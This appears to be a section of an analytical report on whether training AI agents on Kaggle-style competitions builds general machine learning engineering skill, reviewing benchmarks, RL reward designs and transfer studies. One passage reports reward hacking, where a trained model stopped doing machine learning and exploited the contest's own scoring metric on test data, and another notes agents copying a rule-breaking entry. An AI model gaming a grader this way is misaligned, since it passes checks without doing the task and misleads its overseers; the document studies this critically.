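Contests also use much less compute than a lab's biggest jobs. On MLE-bench, an agent has a single Nvidia A10 GPU for 24 hours. One of Hugging Face's small ablations uses 12 times as many GPU-hours, on more powerful chips, and the main SmolLM3 run used more than 11,000 times as many. GPT-4o didn't clearly benefit even from the GPUs it had. Chan and colleagues found that it won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and in the logs they read, it never tried to use the second GPU. Newer models may make better use of a GPU, but tasks that don't need a cluster give them no practice in running one.

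A lab also has to use small experiments to predict what will happen in a much larger run, which it may be able to afford only once. The developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, ran some of their ablations on a three-billion-parameter model. In Hugging Face's experience, engineers can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but they need to test a helpful change for longer before trusting it at full size. MLE-bench contests don't involve this kind of prediction, because their test data are designed to resemble the training data.

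Still, size is a weaker objection than the lack of a metric, because labs run many small experiments and a small task can teach habits useful on a large one.

### Google's scorable tasks

The best argument that many tasks have the form of a competition comes from the natural sciences. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, define a scorable task as one that software can solve by maximising a measurable score, usually its fit to existing observations. They argue that these tasks are found throughout science. One of their examples is predicting protein structure, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024.

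Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system takes a description of the problem, a scoring metric and data. A language model writes a program to solve the problem, and the system runs the program and scores it. The system then picks one of the programs written so far and prompts the model to improve it. It favours programs with high scores, but it also returns to some that it has rarely tried, in case revising them produces a better program. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, it keeps the program with the best score.

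Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 of Kaggle's simpler contests, which they used to tune the balance between improving good programs and exploring neglected ones. They then applied the system to problems in six fields. One problem was combining measurements of individual cells from different laboratories, which requires removing differences between the labs without erasing real biological ones. They tried 87 approaches, and 40 of them beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the top published method, partly because it combined two existing methods.

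That result is impressive, and luck in choosing among many programs probably doesn't explain it, since the team ran the search on one dataset and the final test on six others. ERA's versions also beat the published methods after the team tuned those methods' settings. But the tuning used only five trials per adjustable setting, while each search went through 500 programs, so more tuning might have improved the published methods further.

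ERA also forecast Covid-19 hospital admissions in the United States. In a retrospective test, its average error score was 26, against 29 for the official combination of expert forecasts. From November 2025 it made live predictions, before the outcomes were known, first for flu and soon for Covid-19 too. Google Research (2026) reports that these ranked at or near the top of both public leaderboards.

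For the defence of competition-style training, the encouraging part is that a search procedure tuned on Kaggle contests worked on genomics and epidemics. This suggests that the problems really do have a common form. (It doesn't show that a model gets better through practice, because the contests shaped the search around the model and not the model itself.)

AI labs should suit this approach even better than biology does. They have plenty of data, they can run experiments without waiting for cells to grow, and they can use one set of benchmarks for many experiments. Hugging Face, for example, developed its evaluations once and reused them across many ablations. If a grader that takes a week to write makes a year of work scorable, then most of that year's work has the form of a competition, even though writing the grader does not.

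### Who turns the problem into a score?

In Google's project, people made several decisions without a score to guide them. Aygün and colleagues looked for problems that mattered to scientists, where progress had been slow, and that would help at least one of them with their own research. For the cell data, they narrowed the possible practice datasets to 22 and chose one by hand. They didn't count one existing method as a real competitor because it used information about cell types that the metrics also used, which would have made its score misleading. In the Covid-19 work, they replaced missing values with zeros so that the search could find programs that ran at all.

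Sometimes most of the idea lies in finding a way to score a model's predictions, and the rest is a prediction contest. Existing satellites that measure carbon dioxide precisely cover only a thin strip of the Earth and return to each place every 16 days. A weather satellite can scan a whole hemisphere every ten minutes, but it wasn't built to measure carbon dioxide. Google's researchers realised that the precise measurements could serve as the correct answers for a model that reads the weather satellite's data. Google Research reports that the model can estimate carbon dioxide every ten minutes, and that it agreed with independent measurements from other years and from ground stations.

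Someone also has to maintain the score. One of ERA's six problems was a benchmark for forecasting many kinds of time series, and Aygün and colleagues compared their results with the leaderboard of May 2025. In July, the benchmark's maintainers made major corrections to its data and scoring. In August, they changed one of its categories because some models had seen test data during training. An agent that had spent the spring trying to raise its score on that leaderboard would have had no reason to look for either problem.

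At Google, Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising a predictive model from "genuine scientific discovery", which requires reasoning about theories and causes. They think their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), is moving towards such discovery. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance*, Dorfman and Brenner (2025) expect ERA to save scientists time for creative work and for deciding which questions matter. By May 2026, Google was offering trusted testers a tool built partly on ERA. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) say the system still starts from a scientific problem and a measure of success.

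An AI system might also be able to supply what a contest host provides, but it won't get much practice at this from contests where the host has already done it. The premise that routine engineering has the form of a scored task is therefore roughly right for work that starts after somebody has written a good grader, but much weaker for the work of producing that grader.

The claim that Kaggle-style work fills most of a lab's hours is harder to defend. If routine engineering takes up 70% of those hours, which is a fairly generous figure, more than 71% of that engineering would have to be Kaggle-style to fill over half the lab's hours. Sweeps, baselines and perhaps some ablations would count, but most of the debugging and monitoring that take up so much of engineers' time would not.

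## Are people who win competitions good at the job?

Winning Kaggle contests might be a good sign of engineering skill even if little of a lab's work resembles them, because a test can predict job performance without resembling the job. People have been entering programming and machine learning contests for decades, so there is some evidence about how well the winners did at work and how useful their entries were to companies.

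### The steps that Kaggle leaves out

Julia Evans made the classic objection in 2014 in *Machine learning isn't Kaggle competitions*. She worked on machine learning at the payments company Stripe, but she didn't make the leaderboard when she tried a Kaggle contest. She explained the mismatch using the example of an imaginary startup that predicts flight arrival times.

The startup first has to decide what its predictions are for. It can use the weather forecast to warn passengers the day before a flight, but not to advise someone buying a ticket a month ahead. Then it has to choose a metric. Squared error, a common choice, counts a prediction that is off by 20 hours as four times as bad as one that is off by 10, although Evans thought they were about equally bad. The startup also has to choose the data, perhaps buy more, and reconcile sources that use different names for the same airport.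 Once the model works on historical weather, engineers have to get the same data live, and they need a way to notice if the inputs change six months later. Evans's list has seven steps, and a Kaggle competitor does only one of them, building the model.

Jason Brownlee replied on his site, Machine Learning Mastery, with a post called *Machine Learning is Kaggle Competitions*. He agreed that contests cover one of the seven steps, but thought it was the step that needed a specialist, while a data analyst or even a business analyst could do much of the rest. He also argued that any test of skill must leave out most of the job, as an interview question does. He conceded that the finely tuned models that win contests are fragile and hard to put into production, and that most businesses just want a model that is good enough.

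So Evans and Brownlee mostly disagreed about how hard the other six steps are. For an AI lab, Evans seems closer to right. Hugging Face's engineers needed more skill to work out why their main training run was underperforming than to pick its learning rate, and software such as Google's ERA system can now do a lot of the model-building by itself. But both men argued from experience, without data on how contest winners perform at work.

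### What Netflix did with the winning entries

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The metric was the root mean squared error, which measures how far predicted ratings are from the real ones and penalises large errors most. In *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account from inside Netflix, Amatriain says the company wanted better recommendations and chose rating accuracy as a proxy because it was easier to measure.

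More than 40,000 teams entered the Netflix Prize, according to Netflix. The winners, a merger of three rival teams, reached an error of 0.8567 in 2009. NISS, a US statistics institute, gives this as a 10.06% improvement, which implies an error of about 0.95 for Cinematch, Netflix's own system. Three years of work had therefore reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

Netflix got most of what it used from the competition's first year. That year a team won an interim prize with an 8.43% improvement, after more than 2,000 hours of work on a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix took the two best. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each member and each film with a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. The other was a type of small neural network. Together they had an error of 0.88, which was roughly three quarters of the improvement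 that later won the million-dollar prize. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt them, because they could handle only 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than five billion, and couldn't take account of new ratings as members added them. Both algorithms were still in use in 2013.

The final winning entry blended hundreds of models. Amatriain reports that Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. By then, the company was also less interested in predicting ratings. Evans gave her readers only part of the explanation when she told them that Netflix never used the winning model because it was too complicated.

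The Netflix Prize gave Netflix two algorithms that it used for years, although people sometimes cite it as proof that contests produce nothing useful. It does suggest that the last bit of accuracy, which decides who wins, can be worth very little. This matters for MLE-bench, which scores agents mainly by medals, because an agent that narrowly misses bronze may have built a model nearly as useful as one that won gold.

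### A winning entry that was worth nothing

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal welfare site, hosted a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find a home. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* recounts how a teenager who had come sixth then volunteered to help build the winning solutions into the site. Nine months after the contest closed, he discovered that the winners had obtained the test answers and hidden them in their data, behind layers of ordinary-looking code. He calculated that without the answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team.

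One fraud is weak evidence about the skill of honest competitors. But this entry won first place on the hidden test set, which is supposed to catch entries that don't work, and the problem only came out when somebody tried to use the model. The same thing can happen by accident. DataRobot, a company that sells machine learning software, gives the example of a model that predicts which loan applicants will default. If its data include whether a collection agency ever contacted the applicant, the model will look almost perfect in testing but fail with new applicants, whom no agency has contacted yet.

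PetFinder.my also wanted to know how to improve the pets' profiles. Predicting how fast a pet will find a home doesn't directly show what to change in its profile, so the volunteer found that even the honest entries took a lot more work to use.

### Do contest gains hold up on new data?

A more common suspicion about Kaggle is that competitors raise their scores by tuning to the public leaderboard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) checked this in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compared every entry's score on the public part of the test set with its score on the hidden part, to see whether the hidden scores were worse.

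This rarely happened. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,000 submissions, entries that did better on the public rows also did better on the hidden ones. Even among the top 10% of entries, the gap was at most about one percentage point. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but one of those had split its data badly and the others had very small test sets. (One had about 4,000 examples, but they came from the brains of just seven people.)

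Chan and colleagues did find that Kaggle entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, which is why MLE-bench uses the private one. The two findings are compatible because when hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, a tiny change in score can move an entry far down the ranking.

The study is good evidence that contest gains hold on new data of the same kind, but it can't show that they hold on the job, because in most contests the public and hidden rows are a random split of one dataset. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that changes in the data may be a bigger problem than reusing a test set. For example, a model that predicts flight delays could easily pass their check and still fail when an airline changes its timetable.

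### Did Google find that contest winners were worse employees?

Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Berkson's paradox* (2015) gives his tentative explanation that winners are used to hacking together a fast solution and moving on. People have cited the remark ever since, usually as proof that contests teach bad habits.

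But the same pattern can appear even if contests do no harm. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company. One in five is a contest star, one in five is a careful engineer, and the two traits are independent. The company hires anyone with at least one of them.

| | Careful engineer | Not a careful engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Contest star | 40 hired | 160 hired |
| Not a contest star | 160 hired | 640 rejected |

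Among the applicants, 20% are careful, whether or not they are contest stars. Among the 360 people hired, 20% of the contest stars are careful, compared with 100% of everyone else, because applicants who weren't contest stars had to be careful to get hired. If the company rates its staff on carefulness, it will conclude that contest stars make poor engineers.

The pattern can appear even if contest skill is a good sign. If 30% of the contest stars were careful, compared with 20% of other applicants, the figures among the people hired would be 30% and 100%. Real hiring is less crude, so the distortion would be smaller. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) simulates a company that weighs several things at once, in a population where contest skill and job skill have a slight positive correlation. Among the company's staff, the correlation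 stays positive if the company hires perfectly but turns negative if it gives contests too much weight.

Google probably did give contests too much weight in hiring. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Bartholomew Furrow (2017) says that Google hired him as an intern in the early 2000s after a single phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam, Google's own programming contest. Furrow later led engineering for Code Jam, so he isn't neutral. But he also points out that the study behind Norvig's remark gave the same label to the winner of a major tournament and someone who had lost in a regional round, which would be a serious flaw regardless of his ties to Code Jam.

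In an interview quoted in *Interviewing* (2010), Norvig described a similar result at Google. He said that one of the best signs that an employee would succeed was having received the worst possible score from one of their interviewers. Someone with that score had to impress the company in some other way to get hired, so the result doesn't mean Google should look for people who interview badly.

Norvig later said that the negative correlation between winning contests and job performance had appeared in a small initial dataset and went away when Google gathered more data. The original finding is therefore no reason to think that contest winners are worse at the job. The larger dataset doesn't show that they are better either, though the correlation could still be positive among applicants even if it is zero among the people Google hired.

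### Where the winners ended up

Some contest winners have had extremely successful careers. Jakub Pachocki's *Curriculum Vitae* lists first place in Code Jam in 2012, against more than 35,000 participants, and second place in that year's world finals of the main university programming contest. By 2026 he was OpenAI's chief scientist (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). One of the volunteers who helped PetFinder.my with its AI tools had been first in Kaggle's overall ranking for more than two years and worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA. These examples show that the same person can be good at both contests and the job, but not how often this happens, because nobody compiles lists of champions with ordinary careers.

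Mathematics and science olympiads, contests for school pupils, offer better data because the organisers publish the results. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched olympiad participants with the winners of 126 major science prizes. About one in 56 gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad later won one of these prizes, more than 70 times the rate among graduates of ten leading universities. The relationship is very strong even though olympiad problems look much less like research than Kaggle contests look like machine learning engineering.

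The results varied a lot by subject, though. Participants in the mathematical olympiad won 82% of the prizes that went to former olympians, and most of those prizes were for mathematics. Participants in the chemistry olympiad won one prize, and those in the biology olympiad won none. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether doing well in competitions contributes to later success or only reveals existing talent.

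Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Kaggle medals with performance at work. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) examines whether medals predict later contest results, which should be easier to predict than job performance. It covers about 445,000 entries by individuals in 214 contests. Before ChatGPT's release, someone with one medal from the past year finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than someone with none. Medals older than a year predicted almost nothing. Kaggle's lifetime titles, such as Grandmaster, explained less than 5% of the variation in results within a contest from 2023 onwards. They were still useful for finding the very best, since 32% of the entrants with the highest titles finished in the top tenth, compared with 14% of all entrants. Yao doesn't claim to know why older medals predict so little. The winners may lose skill or interest, or the tools and tasks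 may change.

Even when two abilities are related, the very best people at one are rarely the very best at the other, as *Why the tails come apart* explains. Suppose contest skill and job skill have a correlation of 0.5, which would be high for a hiring test. Someone three standard deviations above average in contests, better than all but about one person in 700, would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above average at work, or around the top 7%. That person would still be a good hire, but probably not a one-in-700 engineer.

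AI labs evidently think contests are worth something. In spring 2026, OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf. Competitors had ten minutes on eight chips to train the best language model they could, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* that top performers might get job interviews, and that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers. Afterwards, OpenAI concluded in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that such challenges can reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence".

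This counts against the view that scored tasks have nothing to do with taste, but OpenAI didn't look only at scores. It also ran a track for experimental ideas, where it cared more about whether an approach was interesting, and its three favourites weren't necessarily the best performers. Most competitors said they used coding agents, and many submissions were small changes to entries that already scored well. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it. Someone reading the entries could tell original ideas from copied ones, which wasn't possible from the leaderboard alone.

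### How much of this applies to AI agents?

Most of the evidence against contests from human competitors is about the tasks, so it applies fairly directly to agents. Kaggle gives an agent the problem, the metric and the data, just as it did for Evans, and the last small gain in accuracy is worth no more to a company when an agent achieves it. An agent that used a leaked answer would also be rewarded in a training environment, unless the designer noticed the leak.

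The evidence in favour is harder to apply to agents. When OpenAI interviews someone who did well in a contest, it treats the result as a sign of abilities that person will also use elsewhere. Pachocki had a doctorate and a list of research papers as well as his trophies. An agent's score may come from practice on very similar tasks, which would make it a much weaker sign of other abilities. MLE-Dojo already gives agents 150 contests to practise on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a system that turns Kaggle datasets into more training tasks in the style of MLE-bench, with the same data layout, submission method and working routine as the evaluation. An agent writes the instructions and prepares the grading, so people no longer have to set up each task.

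Practice on that scale could also make agents more general than human champions. A person who spends 10,000 hours on contests, like the student in Ilya Sutskever's comparison, has 10,000 fewer hours for everything else. A developer can add debugging and data cleaning to an agent's training without cutting the contests, and an agent trained on enough different tasks may learn general methods because they work better than tricks. The olympiad results can't show whether this happens, since nobody can train the same teenager once with the contests and once without, but developers can run that comparison on a model.

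## Does practice on Kaggle-style tasks build general skill in agents?

Several research groups have trained a model on competitions and compared it with the same model before training. The trained models win far more medals, including in competitions they never practised on. Most of the tests in these studies are also Kaggle competitions, however, so the results are good evidence that skill carries over from one competition to another and much weaker evidence that it carries over to other work.

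### How an agent trains on old competitions

The developer first has to turn a finished contest into a task that a program can grade. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, searched a list of 11,649 Kaggle competitions for finished contests with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 gigabytes of data. They had AI agents write the code that prepares the data, makes a new hidden test if necessary and scores an entry. People then reviewed the 160 resulting tasks and dropped six because of problems with the labels or scoring.

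In the sandbox, the agent writes a program that trains a predictive model, runs it, reads the result and tries again. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) describes such a setup. Each version of the program becomes a branch on a tree, so the agent can return to an older version when a new idea fails. It can also exclude a version with a suspiciously high score, which can happen when the answers leak into the training data. When the agent submits an entry, the grader compares its predictions with the hidden answers.

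The developer then has to convert the score into a reward. Contests use different metrics, so Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, used the place an entry would have taken on the human leaderboard. An entry that ranks *p* among *N* competitors scores

*s* = 1 − *p*/*N*,

and a program that fails to produce a valid entry earns nothing. (Cai and colleagues mix in a bonus for improving on an earlier attempt, which the example below leaves out.)

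Their training algorithm builds on a common method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and what it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

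Suppose a contest has 1,000 teams and the model makes four attempts. Three of them would have come 200th, 400th and 600th, and the fourth crashes. The rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.30. The advantages are about 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. The third attempt beat 400 human teams, but training still makes it less likely because the model did better in two of its other attempts.

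A full contest can take hours, so Cai and colleagues trained their model on single steps: writing a first solution, repairing a broken one or improving one that works. Every result became a new starting point for later practice. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, so the system favoured starting points where the rewards varied a lot and there was still room to improve. In each of 400 rounds, the model made eight attempts from each of eight starting points. That comes to about 25,600 graded attempts, which would take a person 14 years if they entered one contest at a time and submitted five entries a day.

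Du and colleagues rewarded their agent by medal rather than by rank. A valid entry earned −0.4 if it missed a medal, 1.0 for bronze or silver, and 2.0 for gold, with up to 0.2 added or subtracted depending on whether it improved on the last entry. An agent that narrowly misses bronze therefore gets a negative reward, even if its model is useful.

### A small model that practised on its own test

One result looks like a triumph for this kind of training until one checks what the model practised on. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a model with only three billion parameters and compared it on 12 MLE-bench contests with far larger models that had no extra training. They report that the small model did best on 8 of the 12 and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%. (By the scores they list, Llama 3.1 405B was ahead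 on one of those eight, so seven seems to be the right count.)

The small model had practised on the same 12 contests. Yang and colleagues trained it separately for each contest, usually for one to three days, and used its score on the test set as the reward. Then they took the best of 128 attempts on that test set. They had also chosen contests where the untrained model could produce at least one valid entry in 128 tries. The result suggests that a lot of graded practice can make up for a small model when there is a single fixed problem to solve. It doesn't show whether that practice helps on new contests, a question they leave to future work.

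Yang and colleagues' account of what went wrong during training is more relevant. In a contest to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed, the model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored better. Many copies of the model were practising at once, and fast programs finished more often, so they supplied more of the updates. To counter this, the researchers weighted each update in proportion to the program's running time. In another contest, competitors had to pick out the words that gave a tweet its mood. The model stopped using machine learning and wrote a program that applied the contest's own similarity metric to the test tweets to search for the best phrase. So practice can build bad habits for real work, especially when people check only the reward.

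### New contests of the same kind

Cai and colleagues removed the 68 contests in MLE-Dojo that overlap with MLE-bench and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the remaining 134. They tested it on MLE-bench-Lite, the 22 easiest contests in MLE-bench. The model's medal rate rose from 27.3% to 51.5%, averaged over three runs.

Part of the improvement came from fewer basic mistakes. Before training, the model produced a valid entry 85% of the time and needed about 18 steps to get its first one. Afterwards it always produced a valid entry and needed fewer than four steps. But fixing those mistakes alone would have raised the medal rate to about 32%, assuming that the contests where the model used to fail were no harder than the others, so most of the gain must have come from better entries.

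In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to make practice faster. Code for the real contests took 196 seconds to run on average, mostly because the datasets were so large. They therefore had AI agents invent small contests modeled on 60 from MLE-bench. One agent kept the structure of a contest, changed the subject and added a difficulty. For example, a contest about identifying animals in photographs became one about classifying road damage in blurred pictures taken from a moving vehicle. Each invented contest had 50 to 200 examples, and the code ran in about 14 seconds.

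After training on 848 tasks with tiny, artificial datasets, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in 6 of the 22 MLE-bench-Lite contests, up from 3. Its valid entries also rose from 15 to 22, which could explain a little under half of the gain in medals. Three extra medals isn't many, but the model got better at real datasets after practising on artificial ones, so it can't simply have learned the peculiarities of particular Kaggle data.

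The improvement depended partly on the scaffold, the software that passes results to the model and organises its attempts. Zhou and colleagues' model went from 3 medals to 6 with the scaffold used in its training. With another scaffold, AIDE, it won 3 medals both before and after training. On a further 62 contests from MLE-Dojo, its average standing against human competitors improved from 29 to 39 out of 100 with one unfamiliar scaffold, but only from 26 to 29 with AIDE.

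Training on an expert's solutions transferred even less well in this experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the model to imitate Claude's solutions to the 60 original contests. On the MLE-Dojo contests, the share of valid entries fell from 71% to 18%, with the same scaffold that the practised model used to reach 84%.

Du and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained MLExpert, a 35-billion-parameter model, using a pool of 288 Kaggle tasks, none of them from MLE-bench. Its medal rate on the same 22 contests rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, level with much larger models such as Kimi-K3. The rate also rose under a different scaffold, from 42.4% to 69.7% with Claude Code, a general programming tool.

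But much of this training wasn't the kind of practice that the defence relies on. Du and colleagues first had the model imitate records of general programming and tool use, which brought the medal rate to 47.0%. The model then imitated a stronger model's work on Kaggle contests and scientific tasks, which brought the rate to 62.1%. Practising for rewards came last and added 10.6 points, less than a third of the total gain. Practice doesn't always help, either. When they used ordinary GRPO for the last stage, the medal rate fell from 62.1% to 56.1%.

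Practice does seem to teach persistence. In Cai and colleagues' study, the untrained model mostly stopped improving within six hours, while the trained one kept winning medals throughout the 12-hour limit. Du and colleagues describe a contest about recognising birds from recordings. MLExpert began with hand-built features of the sound, then switched to a neural network already trained on audio, and then to a better one. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version that had only imitated other models started from about the same score and stopped at 0.88. This is a single example that Du and colleagues picked out, but it shows MLExpert abandoning a weak approach and trying another, a habit that Trenton Bricken said in 2025 wasn't yet generalising very well.

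### What the memorisation checks could miss

In 2024, GPT-4o's medal rate was almost the same with disguised contest descriptions (8.4%) as with the originals (8.5%). Chan and colleagues also measured the model's familiarity with each contest by calculating the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each successive token in the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. GPT-4o did no better on the more familiar contests. A plagiarism detector found no copying when it compared the medal-winning code with 50 leading public solutions to each contest.

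These checks are now dated, and they were never very precise. The standard errors of the two medal rates were 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so memorisation could have added about two points, roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's score, without being detected. Chan and colleagues also warn that the reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect and that they can make no guarantees about later models. For example, a model might read in hundreds of winners' posts that averaging several different kinds of predictor usually helps, then apply that advice to a contest whose name it doesn't recognise.

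Human competitors learn this way too, so it would be odd to call it cheating. For this question, it inflates a score only if the advice works on Kaggle but not on the job. Testing an agent on a disguised contest can't show whether that is the case, because the test still measures only how well the agent does in contests.

Removing overlapping contests from the training data has a similar limit. MLE-bench includes the December 2021 and May 2022 rounds of Kaggle's Tabular Playground Series. A developer could remove both rounds and still train on others from the same series, so the model could get a lot of practice on closely related contests without ever having seen the test.

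### Tests outside Kaggle

Du and colleagues went furthest in testing a contest-trained agent on something else. The table compares MLExpert with the model they started from.

| Test | What the figure measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench-Lite, 22 Kaggle contests | Contests with a medal | 37.9% | 72.7% |
| NatureBench Lite, 10 scientific tasks | Tasks where the agent beats the published result by more than 10% | 0% | 50% |
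| A program for solving maths problems | Problems solved | 23.3% | 43.7% |
| MLS-Bench-Lite, 12 research tasks | Average score from 0 to 1 | 0.322 | 0.425 |

The scientific tasks are probably the worst evidence of transfer, although they look like the best. In NatureBench, an agent tries to match or beat a result from a paper in *Nature* or one of its sister journals. Du and colleagues built training tasks in the same way from other papers in those journals, and MLExpert learned from a stronger model's work on 77 of them. None of these tasks was in the test, but MLExpert had still studied the same kind of task, so its improvement can't count as transfer from Kaggle.

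The maths test is cleaner. The agent had to write a program that uses GPT-4.1 nano, a small, fixed model, to solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The program words the prompts, checks the answers and chooses between them, with at most ten calls to the model per problem. The agent could test its ideas on the 30 problems from 2025, and Du and colleagues then tested the finished program on 90 problems from other years. This task is recognisably AI engineering, and it doesn't involve training a predictor on a table of data.

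Most of that improvement came by the end of the imitation stages, when the figure was 38.1%. Practising for rewards added another 5.6 points, or about five of the 90 problems. Each agent produced only one final program, so a lucky idea in one search could account for a difference of that size.

In MLS-Bench-Lite, the agent tries to improve one component of a research project while everything else stays fixed. It might design a new activation function for a neural network or a better way to cluster data. MLExpert scored higher than the original model on ten of the 12 tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. That is encouraging, but four tasks accounted for 87% of the total improvement, and the original model had scored zero on one of them. On the other eight tasks, the average score rose by only about 0.02.

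These two tests are the best evidence that this kind of training helps outside Kaggle. They don't show how much of the improvement came from Kaggle tasks, because MLExpert also trained on general programming and science. One way to find out would be to train two copies of a model for equally long, one on contests and the other on, say, software repairs, and then test both on a third kind of work. None of these studies did that. Every test also supplied the metric in advance, so even the clearest success is transfer from one kind of scored task to another.

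### Sage-A1.5 and its scientific results

*Sage-A1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports on a model that did better than its predecessor, Agents-A1, at both Kaggle contests and science. Its medal rate on MLE-bench-Lite was 65.2%, up from 43.9%. Its score rose from 4.3% to 20.0% on CritPt, a set of difficult research problems in physics, and from 40.0% to 48.3% on PhD-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

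The team trained for science separately, so this result doesn't show that contest practice carries over to science. It built specialist models for different kinds of work and then trained a single model to learn from them. The science specialist was trained on a stronger model's solutions to scientific problems. Its score on the PhD-level problems rose from 2.5% to 70.0%, a gain large enough to explain the result without Kaggle practice.

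SciCode, which tests writing code for scientific problems, is a better place to look for spillover. Agents-A1 and Sage-A1.5 both scored 44.3% on it, although the newer model was much better at contests and had also trained on software repairs. This is evidence against contest practice building broad skill, but it isn't decisive, because combining specialist models can lose some of their skill. The contest specialist alone had a medal rate of 72.7%, 7.5 points higher than the combined model, so a small gain on SciCode might have been lost in the same way.

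The lab also built separate specialist models for science and for searching the web. It would have had much less reason to do so if training on contests made a model good at research in general.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave the standard theoretical objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for.

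Cai and colleagues' model needed about 25,600 graded attempts to gain 24 points. Under Chollet's distinction, that gain is real but a poor guide to how the model would cope with something new. To measure that, one would give the trained and untrained models the same amount of practice on an unfamiliar kind of task and see which improved more. Du and colleagues' maths and research tests come fairly close, since both models had the same tools and the same number of hours. MLExpert made better use of them, so the training may have improved its ability to learn during a task, at least when it has a score to work towards.

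If Ilya Sutskever's comparison with a student who practises only for contests holds, an agent trained this way will disappoint on other tasks. He also described developers who collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they turned 60 contests into 848. The lack of improvement on SciCode fits his prediction. MLExpert's results outside Kaggle fit it less well, although nobody has used MLExpert in a lab and asked the engineers there how well it performs.

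A good reply to both men is that an agent can be good at its job without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. If a lab needs thousands of hyperparameter sweeps, an agent that has practised on hundreds of contests may run them very well, even if it would do badly at an unfamiliar task.

This reply works only where the job resembles the practice, which is often true of sweeps and baselines but not of writing evaluations or most debugging. It is also weaker if the job keeps changing, because an agent that learns slowly needs a new training environment for each new kind of work. In a field that changes as fast as AI, that could mean building environments constantly.

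### From a benchmark gain to a gain on the job

A simple sum shows how these considerations fit together. Divide the job into types of task, and for each type multiply three numbers: its share of the work, the transfer to it from contests and the gain on the benchmark. Transfer here means how many points the agent improves on that type of task for each point it gains on the benchmark. Then

gain on the job = Σ (share × transfer × benchmark gain).

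Suppose an agent gains 20 points on a benchmark of Kaggle contests. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of work | Share | Transfer | Gain on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very like a contest, such as sweeps | 40% | 0.8 | 6.4 points |
| Somewhat like a contest, such as repairing code that fails a test | 35% | 0.3 | 2.1 points |
| Unlike a contest, such as writing evaluations | 25% | 0 | 0 points |
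| Total | 100% | | 8.5 points |

The agent has improved by 20 points at contests without any cheating, but by only 8.5 points at the job. A developer who presented the 20 points as a gain in engineering ability would be overstating that gain by a factor of more than two.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. If transfer to the middle group were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the gain on the job would be 10.6 points. If only 20% of the work were very like a contest and 55% were somewhat like one, the gain would be 6.5 points. The transfer figures are the hardest to estimate, and the published studies don't report them. Du and colleagues measured medals on one test, solved problems on another and an average score on a third, with no way to convert between them.

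## How do agents perform when no metric is given?

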